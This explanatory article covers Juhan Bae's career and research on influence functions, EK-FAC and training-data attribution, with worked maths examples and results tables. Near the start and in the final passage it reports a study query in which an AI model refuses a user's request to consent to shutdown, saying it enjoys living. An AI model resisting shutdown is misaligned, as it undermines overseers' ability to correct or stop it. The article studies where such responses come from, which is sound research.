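# Juhan Bae: career and research on neural network training and data attribution

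## Bae's career and the ideas behind the research

Juhan Bae is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks train. He also works on training-data attribution, estimating how adding, removing or reweighting particular training examples would change a model's behaviour. Bae was a doctoral student of Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. Working at the AI company Anthropic, Grosse, Bae and colleagues traced language models' outputs back to passages in their training text in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while earlier work of this kind had stopped at about 300 million.

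A language model's output rarely shows where it came from. If a chatbot asks its user not to shut it down, for example, it may be repeating a passage from its training text or drawing on something more general that it learned from many texts. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), Anthropic explained how attribution could help distinguish the two. If the model is splicing old passages together, the most influential training passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. If they share only a theme with it, the model has probably learned a higher-level concept. This inference depends on how accurately influence is estimated, and much of Bae's research concerns that estimation.

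The direct way to find out how a training passage affected a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the passage and seeing what changes. Anthropic called repeated retraining prohibitively expensive for its purpose, and it takes a lot of compute even in academic work. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, replace retraining with a calculation on the existing model. They often give poor results for neural networks, and in 2022 Bae and four co-authors proposed an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, already classifies their proposal as a "classical approach".

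### The career record

The earliest paper that is clearly Bae's is *Learnable Pooling Methods for Video Classification* (Kmiec, Bae and An, October 2018). Kmiec, Bae and An, who all gave University of Toronto addresses, looked for better ways to combine descriptions of a video's separate frames into one description of the whole. They entered the results in a YouTube video-understanding competition. The work is unrelated to attribution. The paper links to code under the account name "pomonam", and the GitHub profile of that name links to juhanbae.com and displays code for several of the later papers with Grosse.

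Bae's first joint paper with Grosse, *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (Bae, Zhang and Grosse, 2018), followed a month later. It dealt with Bayesian neural networks, which express uncertainty by keeping a probability distribution over their weights. Fitting that distribution requires information about curvature, which is often approximated with K-FAC, a method that builds each layer's large curvature matrix out of two small ones. K-FAC misestimates the amount of variation along individual directions, so Bae, Zhang and Grosse kept its directions but recomputed the scale along each one. In the reported regression and classification tests, the corrected version did consistently better than the uncorrected one. The same correction gives EK-FAC, the compact curvature approximation that made the 2023 study of language models computationally feasible.

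Grosse is an associate professor of computer science and a founding member of the Vector Institute, according to the University of Toronto, and also works on training-data attribution as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Grosse's *Publications* page at the university lists nine conference papers with Bae between 2020 and 2025, besides the 2023 study. The first is on Delta-STN, a method for tuning hyperparameters (settings chosen outside ordinary training, such as a learning rate). The others cover the shape of loss landscapes, optimisation, data compression and attribution, which is the subject of most of the papers from 2022 onwards.

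That list is more reliable than a search by name. The *Juhan Bae* page in the dblp bibliography also includes papers from 2013 to 2015 on topics such as video stabilisation and visual tracking, and a 2018 paper on ultra-high-definition broadcasting. These are probably by someone else with the same name, because none of their co-authors appears on any of the Toronto papers, and the broadcasting paper came out in the same year as Bae's first work with Grosse.

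The best evidence for Bae's time at Anthropic is a talk Grosse gave on 9 December 2023, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*. Grosse (2023), who was a visiting researcher at Anthropic, said that Bae and Cem Anil were both students "who were working at Anthropic" and that the study "relies heavily on Juhan's PhD work". The study, which Anthropic announced on 8 August 2023, names Grosse, Bae and Anil as equal core contributors and lists all three as affiliated with Toronto and Vector. Neither source gives Bae's job title or the dates Bae started and stopped working at the company.

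Later papers list Bae at Toronto, either again or still. At NeurIPS 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues presented *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, which introduced SOURCE, an attribution method for models trained in stages. A co-author's post on Hugging Face credits Bae with leading that work, together with Wu Lin and Grosse. The paper gives Bae's affiliations as Toronto and Vector, and lists Anthropic only for Grosse.

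In *IF-GUIDE* (June 2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues used influence functions to find the training text that makes a language model toxic. They first tried the standard method on a small model, ranking its training data by influence on toxic outputs, deleting the top tenth and retraining. This reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half the data reduced it by only 33% and made the model distinctly worse at ordinary text. They got much better results by scoring individual tokens (words or pieces of words), subtracting each token's influence on harmless outputs, and penalising the model during training for predicting the worst ones. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. The paper lists Bae at Toronto and a co-author, Nicholas Carlini, at Anthropic, which suggests that Bae was no longer at Anthropic, or at least did not do this work there.

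A July 2025 paper with Grosse, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, again lists Bae at Toronto and Vector. The latest dated affiliation, from September 2025, is the University of Toronto alone. That month, in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider can do without access to the model. They found that a stand-in model trained on the same data gives usable attribution scores if it belongs to the same family of architectures as the original, but not otherwise.

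It is unknown whether Bae has completed the doctorate, and no thesis title or date is known. Bae's current position is also unknown. The GitHub profile lists Seoul as a location but no employer, and an affiliation on a paper may show where someone did the work rather than where they were when it was published.

### From loss to influence

Training a neural network means searching for parameters that make a *loss* small. The loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model it is large when the model gave low probability to the text that actually came next. Averaging over all $N$ training examples gives the training cost:

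$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta).$$

The *gradient*, written $\nabla$, collects the slopes of such a function, one for each parameter. Training repeatedly moves the parameters slightly downhill, against the gradient of the cost, and at the lowest point $\theta^\star$ that gradient is zero. The *Hessian* $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Curvature is high across a narrow valley and almost zero on a plain.

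Adding one more example $z_m$ to the training data with an adjustable weight $\epsilon$ changes the quantity to minimise to $\mathcal{J}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$. At $\epsilon=0$ nothing has changed. At $\epsilon=1/N$ the new example counts as much as each of the others, and a weight of $-1/N$ on an example already in the data removes it. The *response function* maps each weight $\epsilon$ to the best set of parameters for that weight, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. The same idea applies to anything else held fixed during training. In Delta-STN, for instance, Bae and Grosse approximated how the best parameters change with a hyperparameter.

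An *influence function* is the slope of the response function at $\epsilon=0$. Its formula takes only a few steps. At the best parameters the total gradient is zero, whatever the weight:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian times the slope one wants, and all that survives of the second is the gradient of the new example's loss. Rearranging gives the formula as Grosse and Bae's 2023 study states it:

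$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\mathbf{H}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The derivative of the best parameters with respect to the example's added weight is minus the inverse Hessian times that example's gradient. The minus sign appears because the parameters move in a direction that lowers the new example's loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other examples limit that movement. If the new example's gradient is equally large in two independent directions, but the cost curves a hundred times more sharply along one of them, the optimum moves a hundred times less in that direction. Flat directions can therefore contribute heavily to the result. When Wang and colleagues removed the low-curvature part of the calculation as a test, they found that good influence estimates depended on it.

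A list of changes to a billion parameters is hard to interpret, so researchers usually ask how a training example affects some quantity $f(\theta)$, such as the log-probability of a particular response. By the chain rule, the training example's influence on $f$ is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the slope above, and multiplying the result by $\epsilon$ gives the predicted change in $f$. Researchers can multiply the gradient of $f$ by the inverse Hessian once and then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient, whereas retraining would require a separate run for each example.

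### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and its loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. If the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average loss is lowest at their mean, so $\theta^\star=3$. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1.

A new point at 10 has weight $1/4$, the same as each existing point. The gradient of its loss at $\theta=3$ is $3-10=-7$, so the formula gives a slope of $-1\times(-7)=7$. The predicted shift is $7\times\tfrac14=1.75$, and the influence estimate of the new fit is $3+1.75=4.75$. The exact new fit is the average of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, which is 4.4.

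The estimate overshoots by 0.35 because the formula uses the curvature of the old cost. The new point brings curvature of its own, a quarter of a unit, and raises the total from 1 to 1.25. It also pulls less hard as the parameter moves towards it. The exact response function here is

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\frac{3+10\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}=3+\frac{7\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},$$

a curve that bends below its starting slope, and the influence function follows the straight line. Dividing the predicted shift of 1.75 by the new curvature of 1.25 recovers the true shift, 1.4.

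When a point is removed, by contrast, the formula underestimates the change. Removing the 6 from 1, 2, 3 and 6 lowers the average from 3 to 2, but the formula predicts a fall of only 0.75, to 2.25. Removing the point also reduces the curvature of the objective, so the fit moves further than the old curvature implies.

Both errors shrink quickly as the weight gets smaller. The overshoot in the first case is $7\epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon)$, so with a thousand data points averaging 3 instead of four such points, it would be about 0.000007. A single document has a tiny weight among the billions of words in a language model's training text, so this source of error is seldom the main worry for language models.

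Predicting a quantity other than $\theta$ can add a further error. Suppose we want to predict the loss on a test point at 8. The loss is 12.5 when $\theta=3$, and the influence formula predicts that adding the 10 will lower it by 8.75. The actual reduction is 6.02. Part of the excess comes from the overshoot in $\theta$, and the rest from treating the test loss as a straight line when it is a parabola.

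The example also suits the method because its loss has exactly one lowest point, and the fit is exactly there. A large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse and there may be no single best setting. Engineers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting, and at such a point the loss may even curve downwards in some directions. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian has 52 billion rows and as many columns, which is far too many to store, let alone invert, so any usable method has to approximate it.

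A more accurate inverse-Hessian calculation improves the predictions: Wang and colleagues used one to reach a rank correlation of around 0.5 between predicted and actual results of retraining in many of their tests, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. But a more accurate calculation does not explain what the formula means for a network that has no unique optimum and never finished training. Bae, Nathan Ng, Alston Lo, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Grosse addressed that question in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Their answer was a different response function, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which stays close to the network's state at the end of training.

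## From tuning hyperparameters to tracing training data

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) showed that adding the right random noise to a network's weights lets a curvature-based training method fit a Bayesian neural network. In a 2018 paper, Bae, Guodong Zhang and Grosse kept that procedure but replaced K-FAC with its eigenvalue-corrected form. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $p$ outputs, K-FAC builds all its scales from $n+p$ numbers, while the corrected form has a separate scale for each of the $n\times p$ directions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correction raised test accuracy from 85.52% to 87.07%. With data augmentation and batch normalisation, two common training aids, the gain was only 0.21 points. Bae used the corrected form again in 2022 to speed up training.

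The work on hyperparameters (2020) and the work on influence functions (2022) both depend on the derivative of a response function. Let $\mathcal{L}_T(\theta,h)$ be the training loss, where $h$ is anything held fixed while the parameters $\theta$ adjust. The best parameters then change with $h$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{dh}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_T}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial h}.$$

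If $h$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, the expression describes how the trained weights shift as the penalty gets stronger. If $h$ is the extra weight on one training example, the last factor is that example's gradient, and the expression is the influence function. The papers are similar in this respect, but the 2022 paper does not cite the 2020 one, and neither gives a reason for Bae's change of subject.

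### Tuning as a two-level problem

Engineers cannot use the training loss to choose how strong a penalty should be, because a network always fits its training data best with no penalty. They therefore compare settings on separate validation data. This makes tuning a two-level problem. The inner level finds the best weights for given hyperparameters, and the outer level finds the hyperparameters whose best weights do well on the validation data. Random search handles the outer level by training many networks with different settings, whereas *Δ-STN* (Bae and Grosse, 2020) follows a gradient.

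Suppose a model has one weight $w$, a training loss of $\tfrac12(w-3)^2+\tfrac12hw^2$ and a validation loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. The training data pull $w$ towards 3 and the penalty pulls it towards 0. The training loss is lowest where $(w-3)+hw=0$, so the response function is $w=3/(1+h)$. At $h=1$ this gives $w=1.5$, and the derivative with respect to $h$ is $-3/(1+h)^2=-0.75$. The general formula gives the same derivative, $-1.5/2=-0.75$, because the curvature is $1+h=2$ and the mixed derivative is $w=1.5$.

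The validation loss has a slope of $1.5-1=0.5$ in $w$. By the chain rule, its slope in $h$ is $0.5\times(-0.75)=-0.375$, so raising $h$ lowers the loss. Small steps in this direction lead to $h=2$, where $w=1$ and the validation loss is zero.

For a real network, calculating the inverse curvature at every tuning step takes a lot of computation. Self-Tuning Networks (STNs), the method that Delta-STN improves on, learn the response instead. An STN contains a *hypernetwork*, a model that outputs the weights of another model, here through a linear rule $w=\Phi h+\phi_0$. The algorithm adds random noise to the hyperparameters and trains the hypernetwork to produce weights that have a low training loss at those noisy values. It then moves the hyperparameters down the validation gradient and repeats, all within a single training run. The method can also tune settings that have no usable derivative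 in the training loss, such as the dropout rate, which is the fraction of a network's units randomly switched off during training.

Bae and Grosse found that the linear rule does not separate the effect of changing $h$ from ordinary progress in training. Both alter $\Phi$, because $\Phi$ multiplies $h$ itself and not the change in $h$. In the example above, let $\Phi$ and $\phi_0$ both start at zero, with $h=1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise. The training loss has a slope of $-3$ at $w=0$, so the first step sets $\Phi$ to $+0.3$. This implies that $w$ rises with $h$, when it actually falls. Early in training, errors like this push the hyperparameters away from zero whatever their proper values are, and Bae and Grosse sometimes found this effect very strong. Hyperparameters far from zero also make the hypernetwork's loss much steeper in one direction than in others, which slows its training.

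Delta-STN computes the weights from the difference between the hyperparameters $h$ and their current value $h_0$, using the rule $w=w_0+\Theta(h-h_0)$. The term $w_0$ is the current weights, and $\Theta$ is the response Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every weight with respect to every hyperparameter. The algorithm trains $w_0$ on the ordinary training loss without noise, and adds noise to the hyperparameters only when training $\Theta$. An STN trains everything with noise, which gives slightly wrong weights even in penalised linear regression.

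The remaining fault is that when the noise is large, an STN fits a straight line to a curved response over a wide range and gets the slope at the centre wrong, which is all that tuning needs. Delta-STN therefore replaces the network's output with its linear approximation around $w_0$, which takes little compute. Bae and Grosse proved that for a quadratic training loss the best $\Theta$ is exactly the response Jacobian. A full $\Theta$ would be far too large for a real network, so in practice the method learns one response matrix per layer and uses the hyperparameters to scale its rows.

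They tested the method on six tasks, tuning between 3 and 26 hyperparameters at once. The table gives results on test data for the four larger tasks. The first three rows are image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, scored by loss. The last is an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, scored by perplexity. Lower is better for both. "Centred STN" uses the new rule and the noise-free training of $w_0$ but not the linear approximation.

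| Network (hyperparameters tuned) | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | STN | Centred STN | Delta-STN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (18) | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.488 | 0.450 | 0.446 |
| VGG16 (26) | 0.595 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.321 | 0.296 |
| ResNet18 (19) | 0.298 | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| LSTM (7) | 81.46 | 69.29 | 67.78 | 66.67 | 66.26 |

Delta-STN also had the lowest test loss on the two easier tasks, though by small margins (0.038 against 0.041 for an STN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits). On ResNet18 the original STN did worse than random search, which suggests that its faults were serious in practice. The centred version achieved more than half of Delta-STN's improvement over the STN on every task.

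### Judging a single training step

Delta-STN can tune only hyperparameters that appear in the training loss. The learning rate does not: it affects the route to a low point, but the low point stays where it is. Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Proximal Optimization*, tuned learning rates by scoring individual training steps. Their objective for a step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is

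$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{batch}}(\theta')+\lambda_F\,D_{\text{outputs}}(\theta',\theta)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the current batch of examples. The second penalises changes to the network's outputs on other examples, and the third penalises changes to its weights. Bae, Vicol and colleagues showed why both penalties help, using the example of fitting a curve to one new point. With only the weight penalty, the step shifts the whole curve and overwrites earlier predictions. With only the output penalty, the curve spikes at the new point and predictions at neighbouring points don't improve. With both, the curve adjusts locally and those predictions improve.

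Every ten updates, their algorithm takes a trial step, evaluates this objective and adjusts the learning rate to reduce it. It can learn a *preconditioner* the same way. This is a matrix that rescales the gradient so that training takes larger steps in flat directions and smaller ones in steep directions. If the loss is roughly linear over a step and the output penalty is roughly quadratic, the best preconditioner is $(\lambda_F\mathbf{G}+\lambda_W\mathbf{I})^{-1}$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is the curvature of the output penalty and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. In practice, they used the compact EK-FAC form for the preconditioner and learned its entries, which avoids inverting any matrices.

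The learned rates generally beat the best fixed rate but not a good schedule designed by hand. With a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, the best fixed rate gave 93.46% test accuracy, the learned rate 95.50% and the hand-designed schedule 95.98%. The learned preconditioner helped AlexNet most. AlexNet reached 52.35% with it on CIFAR-100, a harder version of the task, compared with 46.24% with K-FAC. With ResNet-32, the learned preconditioner only matched ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Bae, Vicol and colleagues still had to search for good values of $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_W$.

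Second-order methods take fewer steps but do more work in each, so the fair comparison is by time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which Bae co-wrote, analysed the AlgoPerf competition, which timed how quickly 18 training algorithms reached set targets on eight tasks. Distributed Shampoo won the category in which entrants could try several hyperparameter settings. On average it trained about 28% faster than the baseline, but it was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks and did not reliably reach the target on one. The analysis calls Shampoo's approach "non-diagonal preconditioning", while the 2022 paper on Amortized Proximal Optimization counts Shampoo as a second-order method.

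### What influence functions approximate

By 2022 there was good evidence that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining poorly in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones, such as the image classifier ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the penalty on large weights and on the test example.

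In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and four co-authors kept the formula and looked for the quantity that it does approximate. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it had finished. With the sign convention used above, where $\epsilon=-1/N$ removes an example, their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

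The first term replaces the training loss. In it, $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$, and $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, which is the loss at the new output minus the value predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, where $y^s$ is the old output. This no longer depends on the true label $t$, so the term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions. The second term raises or lowers the weight of the example in question, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Like Amortized Proximal Optimization, which appeared six months earlier, the objective balances a loss, a change in outputs and a change in weights.

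At $\epsilon=0$ the objective only penalizes moving away from $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ minimizes it even if training stopped early. The slope of the PBRF there is $-(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s)$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Researchers were already using this formula as a practical substitute for the classical one, with the *damping* term $\lambda\mathbf{I}$ added to make the matrix invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that using the Gauss–Newton Hessian and damping makes the formula the exact influence for the PBRF.

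The earlier example, with the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 and a best fit of 3, shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. If training stopped at 2.5, removing the 3 and training to the end raises the fit to 3. All of that change comes from the extra training, because training to the end on all four points would also have given 3. The PBRF without damping instead gives a fall of 0.17, because at 2.5 the removed point was pulling the fit upwards. The influence formula gives a fall of 0.125.

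Bae and co-authors split the discrepancy between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: retraining from scratch and retraining from $\theta^s$ can end at different solutions.
- Proximity gap: damping penalises movement away from $\theta^s$, and ordinary retraining does not.
- Non-convergence gap: retraining continues unfinished training, while the PBRF holds the old predictions in place.
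- Linearisation error: the influence function follows a straight line, and the PBRF bends.
- Solver error: the software only approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

To measure each part, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they trained networks under a series of objectives that leads from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at a time. They then measured the average distance between the outputs of neighbouring networks in the series. The models were logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks), an eight-layer autoencoder that reconstructs images, four convolutional image classifiers and a two-layer Transformer language model. Some of the results were:

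| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
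| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression has a single best solution and its training had converged, so all five parts of the discrepancy vanish. In the neural networks, most of the discrepancy comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps, which separate the PBRF from retraining. The linearisation and solver errors, which separate the influence estimate from the PBRF, are mostly tiny, except in the Transformer, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. Of the models tested, the Transformer is the most similar to the language models that Bae studied a year later.

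The predicted changes in test loss follow the same pattern. For the perceptron on MNIST, influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from $\theta^s$ and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Agreement with the PBRF was weaker for the ranking of examples, which matters for finding the most influential ones. For LeNet, a small image classifier, the rank correlation was only 0.52. These comparisons did not include the Transformer.

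### The dispute over retraining

A high correlation with the PBRF is less impressive than it seems, because the formula gives the PBRF's slope by design. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) makes this objection, describing the PBRF's objective as non-standard and "chosen specifically to be closer to influence functions". The experiments do show that the PBRF changes nearly linearly with the weight of one example, which was not obvious for deep networks, but they don't show whether the PBRF is worth knowing.

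Bae and co-authors argued that the PBRF is still useful, because many uses of influence functions never needed exact retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small MNIST training set, then ranked all the examples by how strongly training on each one affected the network's loss on that same example. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. Researchers can also use the PBRF as a definite target when comparing ways of approximating the inverse matrix.

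They also argued that part of the mismatch with retraining comes from retraining itself. If a network has not finished training, retraining it without an example mostly measures the effect of training for longer, which they called a "nuisance". To check this, they continued training one copy with the example and another without it, and took the difference. The correlation between this difference and influence estimates was higher than with ordinary retraining, rising from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST.

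This defence works for the non-convergence gap but not for the warm-start gap. Whether a chatbot would still give a certain answer if its developer had never used a certain document is a question about training from scratch. Across the five networks tested on MNIST, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, which is too low to answer that question. The PBRF differs from retraining even after subtracting the extra training. In the example with four numbers, finished training gives 3 with or without the removed point, but the PBRF still gives a fall of 0.17.

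*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that influence functions can in general predict only the effect of fine-tuning on the changed loss for a limited time. Bae and co-authors had made a similar point, comparing the proximity term to taking only a limited number of steps from the trained network. The two papers broadly agree on what the formula can predict and disagree mostly about whether that is what users want to know. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) called the cause of influence functions' poor results unclear and examined the metrics and procedures that earlier work had used for validation.

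Papers still used influence functions in different ways in late 2026. *Under the Influence* (2026) derives them from leave-one-out retraining and assumes that training reached a true minimum. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) takes the PBRF as the quantity to approximate and applies it to whole groups of training examples. The 2022 experiments give some reason for caution about large groups, because the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew as Bae and co-authors removed a larger share of the training data.

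## The Anthropic study of language models

The 2022 experiments used small networks. Grosse and colleagues applied the same formula to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, again with the PBRF as the target. They did not state in the paper how its three core contributors divided the work, though Grosse credited Nelson Elhage with building the core infrastructure. Bae's earlier work is easiest to see in the methods, which use the PBRF and EK-FAC, a technique Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018.

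Each search starts from a *query*, made up of a prompt and a completion. The quantity $f$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to the completion given the prompt. The search looks for the 512-token training sequences that would raise $f$ most if one more copy of the sequence were added to the training data. A sequence's score is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the slope of the PBRF, so computing it requires the inverse of $\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ and the gradient of the sequence's loss.

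Applying the inverse Hessian and computing the loss gradients both take a lot of computation. LiSSA, the usual way to apply the inverse, often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query. Each candidate sequence has its own loss gradient, and computing these for the whole training corpus would cost about as much as pretraining the model, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. A simple search would repeat that computation for every query.

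### Inverting the curvature

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature block has $10^{12}$ entries, one for each pair of weights. EK-FAC approximates this block without building it. It ignores curvature between different layers, runs the model on sample text, and records each layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. To compute these gradients, it uses next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions as the targets. It then averages the products of pairs of inputs to get a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix $\mathbf{A}$, and does the same with the gradients to get a second matrix of that size, $\mathbf{S}$. Together the two matrices have 2 million entries. Multiplying an entry of $\mathbf{A}$ by an entry of $\mathbf{S}$ estimates an entry of the full block.

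The saving in computation is even larger. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so the full block would need about $10^{18}$ operations and the two small matrices together about $2\times10^9$.

The method described so far is plain K-FAC, which is accurate only if inputs and gradients vary independently. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input and gradient are both 1 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. Then $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ are each 0.5, and K-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.25. The true value, the average of $(as)^2$, is 0.5. If the gradient is instead 0 when the input is 1 and 1 when the input is 0, K-FAC still gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.

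EK-FAC corrects the scale. It finds the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$, the directions in which each matrix only stretches or shrinks. Pairing each of the 1,000 eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$ with each of the 1,000 of $\mathbf{S}$ gives a million directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC then makes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and replaces K-FAC's estimates with these million corrected eigenvalues. In both one-weight examples, the correction gives the true value. EK-FAC does not change the directions, which may still be wrong in larger layers.

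The correction also helped with long sequences. A language model's gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens, which are related to one another. Grosse and colleagues computed $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ as if the tokens were independent, but used the full summed gradients for the eigenvalues.

The study then added a damping term $\lambda$, set to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, to every eigenvalue in that layer. To apply the inverse, the software rotates the query's gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by its damped eigenvalue and rotates the result back. With $\lambda=0.1$, it divides by 2.1 where the eigenvalue is 2 and by 0.11 where it is 0.01. This takes a few matrix multiplications per query and no iteration.

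Storing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues takes 3 million numbers for this layer, three times as many as its weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team saved memory by splitting $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ into two blocks each. In all four models they analysed only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

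Grosse said the team first thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline, too fast to be accurate. They compared it with the PBRF on several small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did and took far less time to compute when there were several queries. They were also better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature.

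### Searching the training text

The team first tried narrowing the candidates with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed influence only for those. But a filter based on shared words removes passages that express a similar idea in different words, which the team most wanted to find.

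The researchers instead used the filtered results to judge how much unfiltered text to search. From the distribution of scores in unfiltered text, they estimated how many random sequences they would need to search to find ten as influential as the top ten filtered results. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they searched at least 10 million sequences, or roughly 5 billion tokens.

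*Query batching* made this practical. A training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for many queries if the query gradients, already multiplied by the inverse curvature, all fit in memory. Each query gradient normally has as many entries as the model has parameters. The team compressed them by storing each layer's gradient matrix as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The compression hardly changed the scores. Grosse described running queries in batches of about 50.

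### What the influential text looked like

Influence was uneven but spread over many sequences. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, so these completions seem to depend on many sequences.

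Grosse and colleagues found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary responses. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six queries for famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. The top results always contained the passage itself.

The most consistent change with model size was in how the influential text related to the query. In the shutdown query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with this response but little else. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, and another about a coalition government with no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a scene from the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares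 to leave, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

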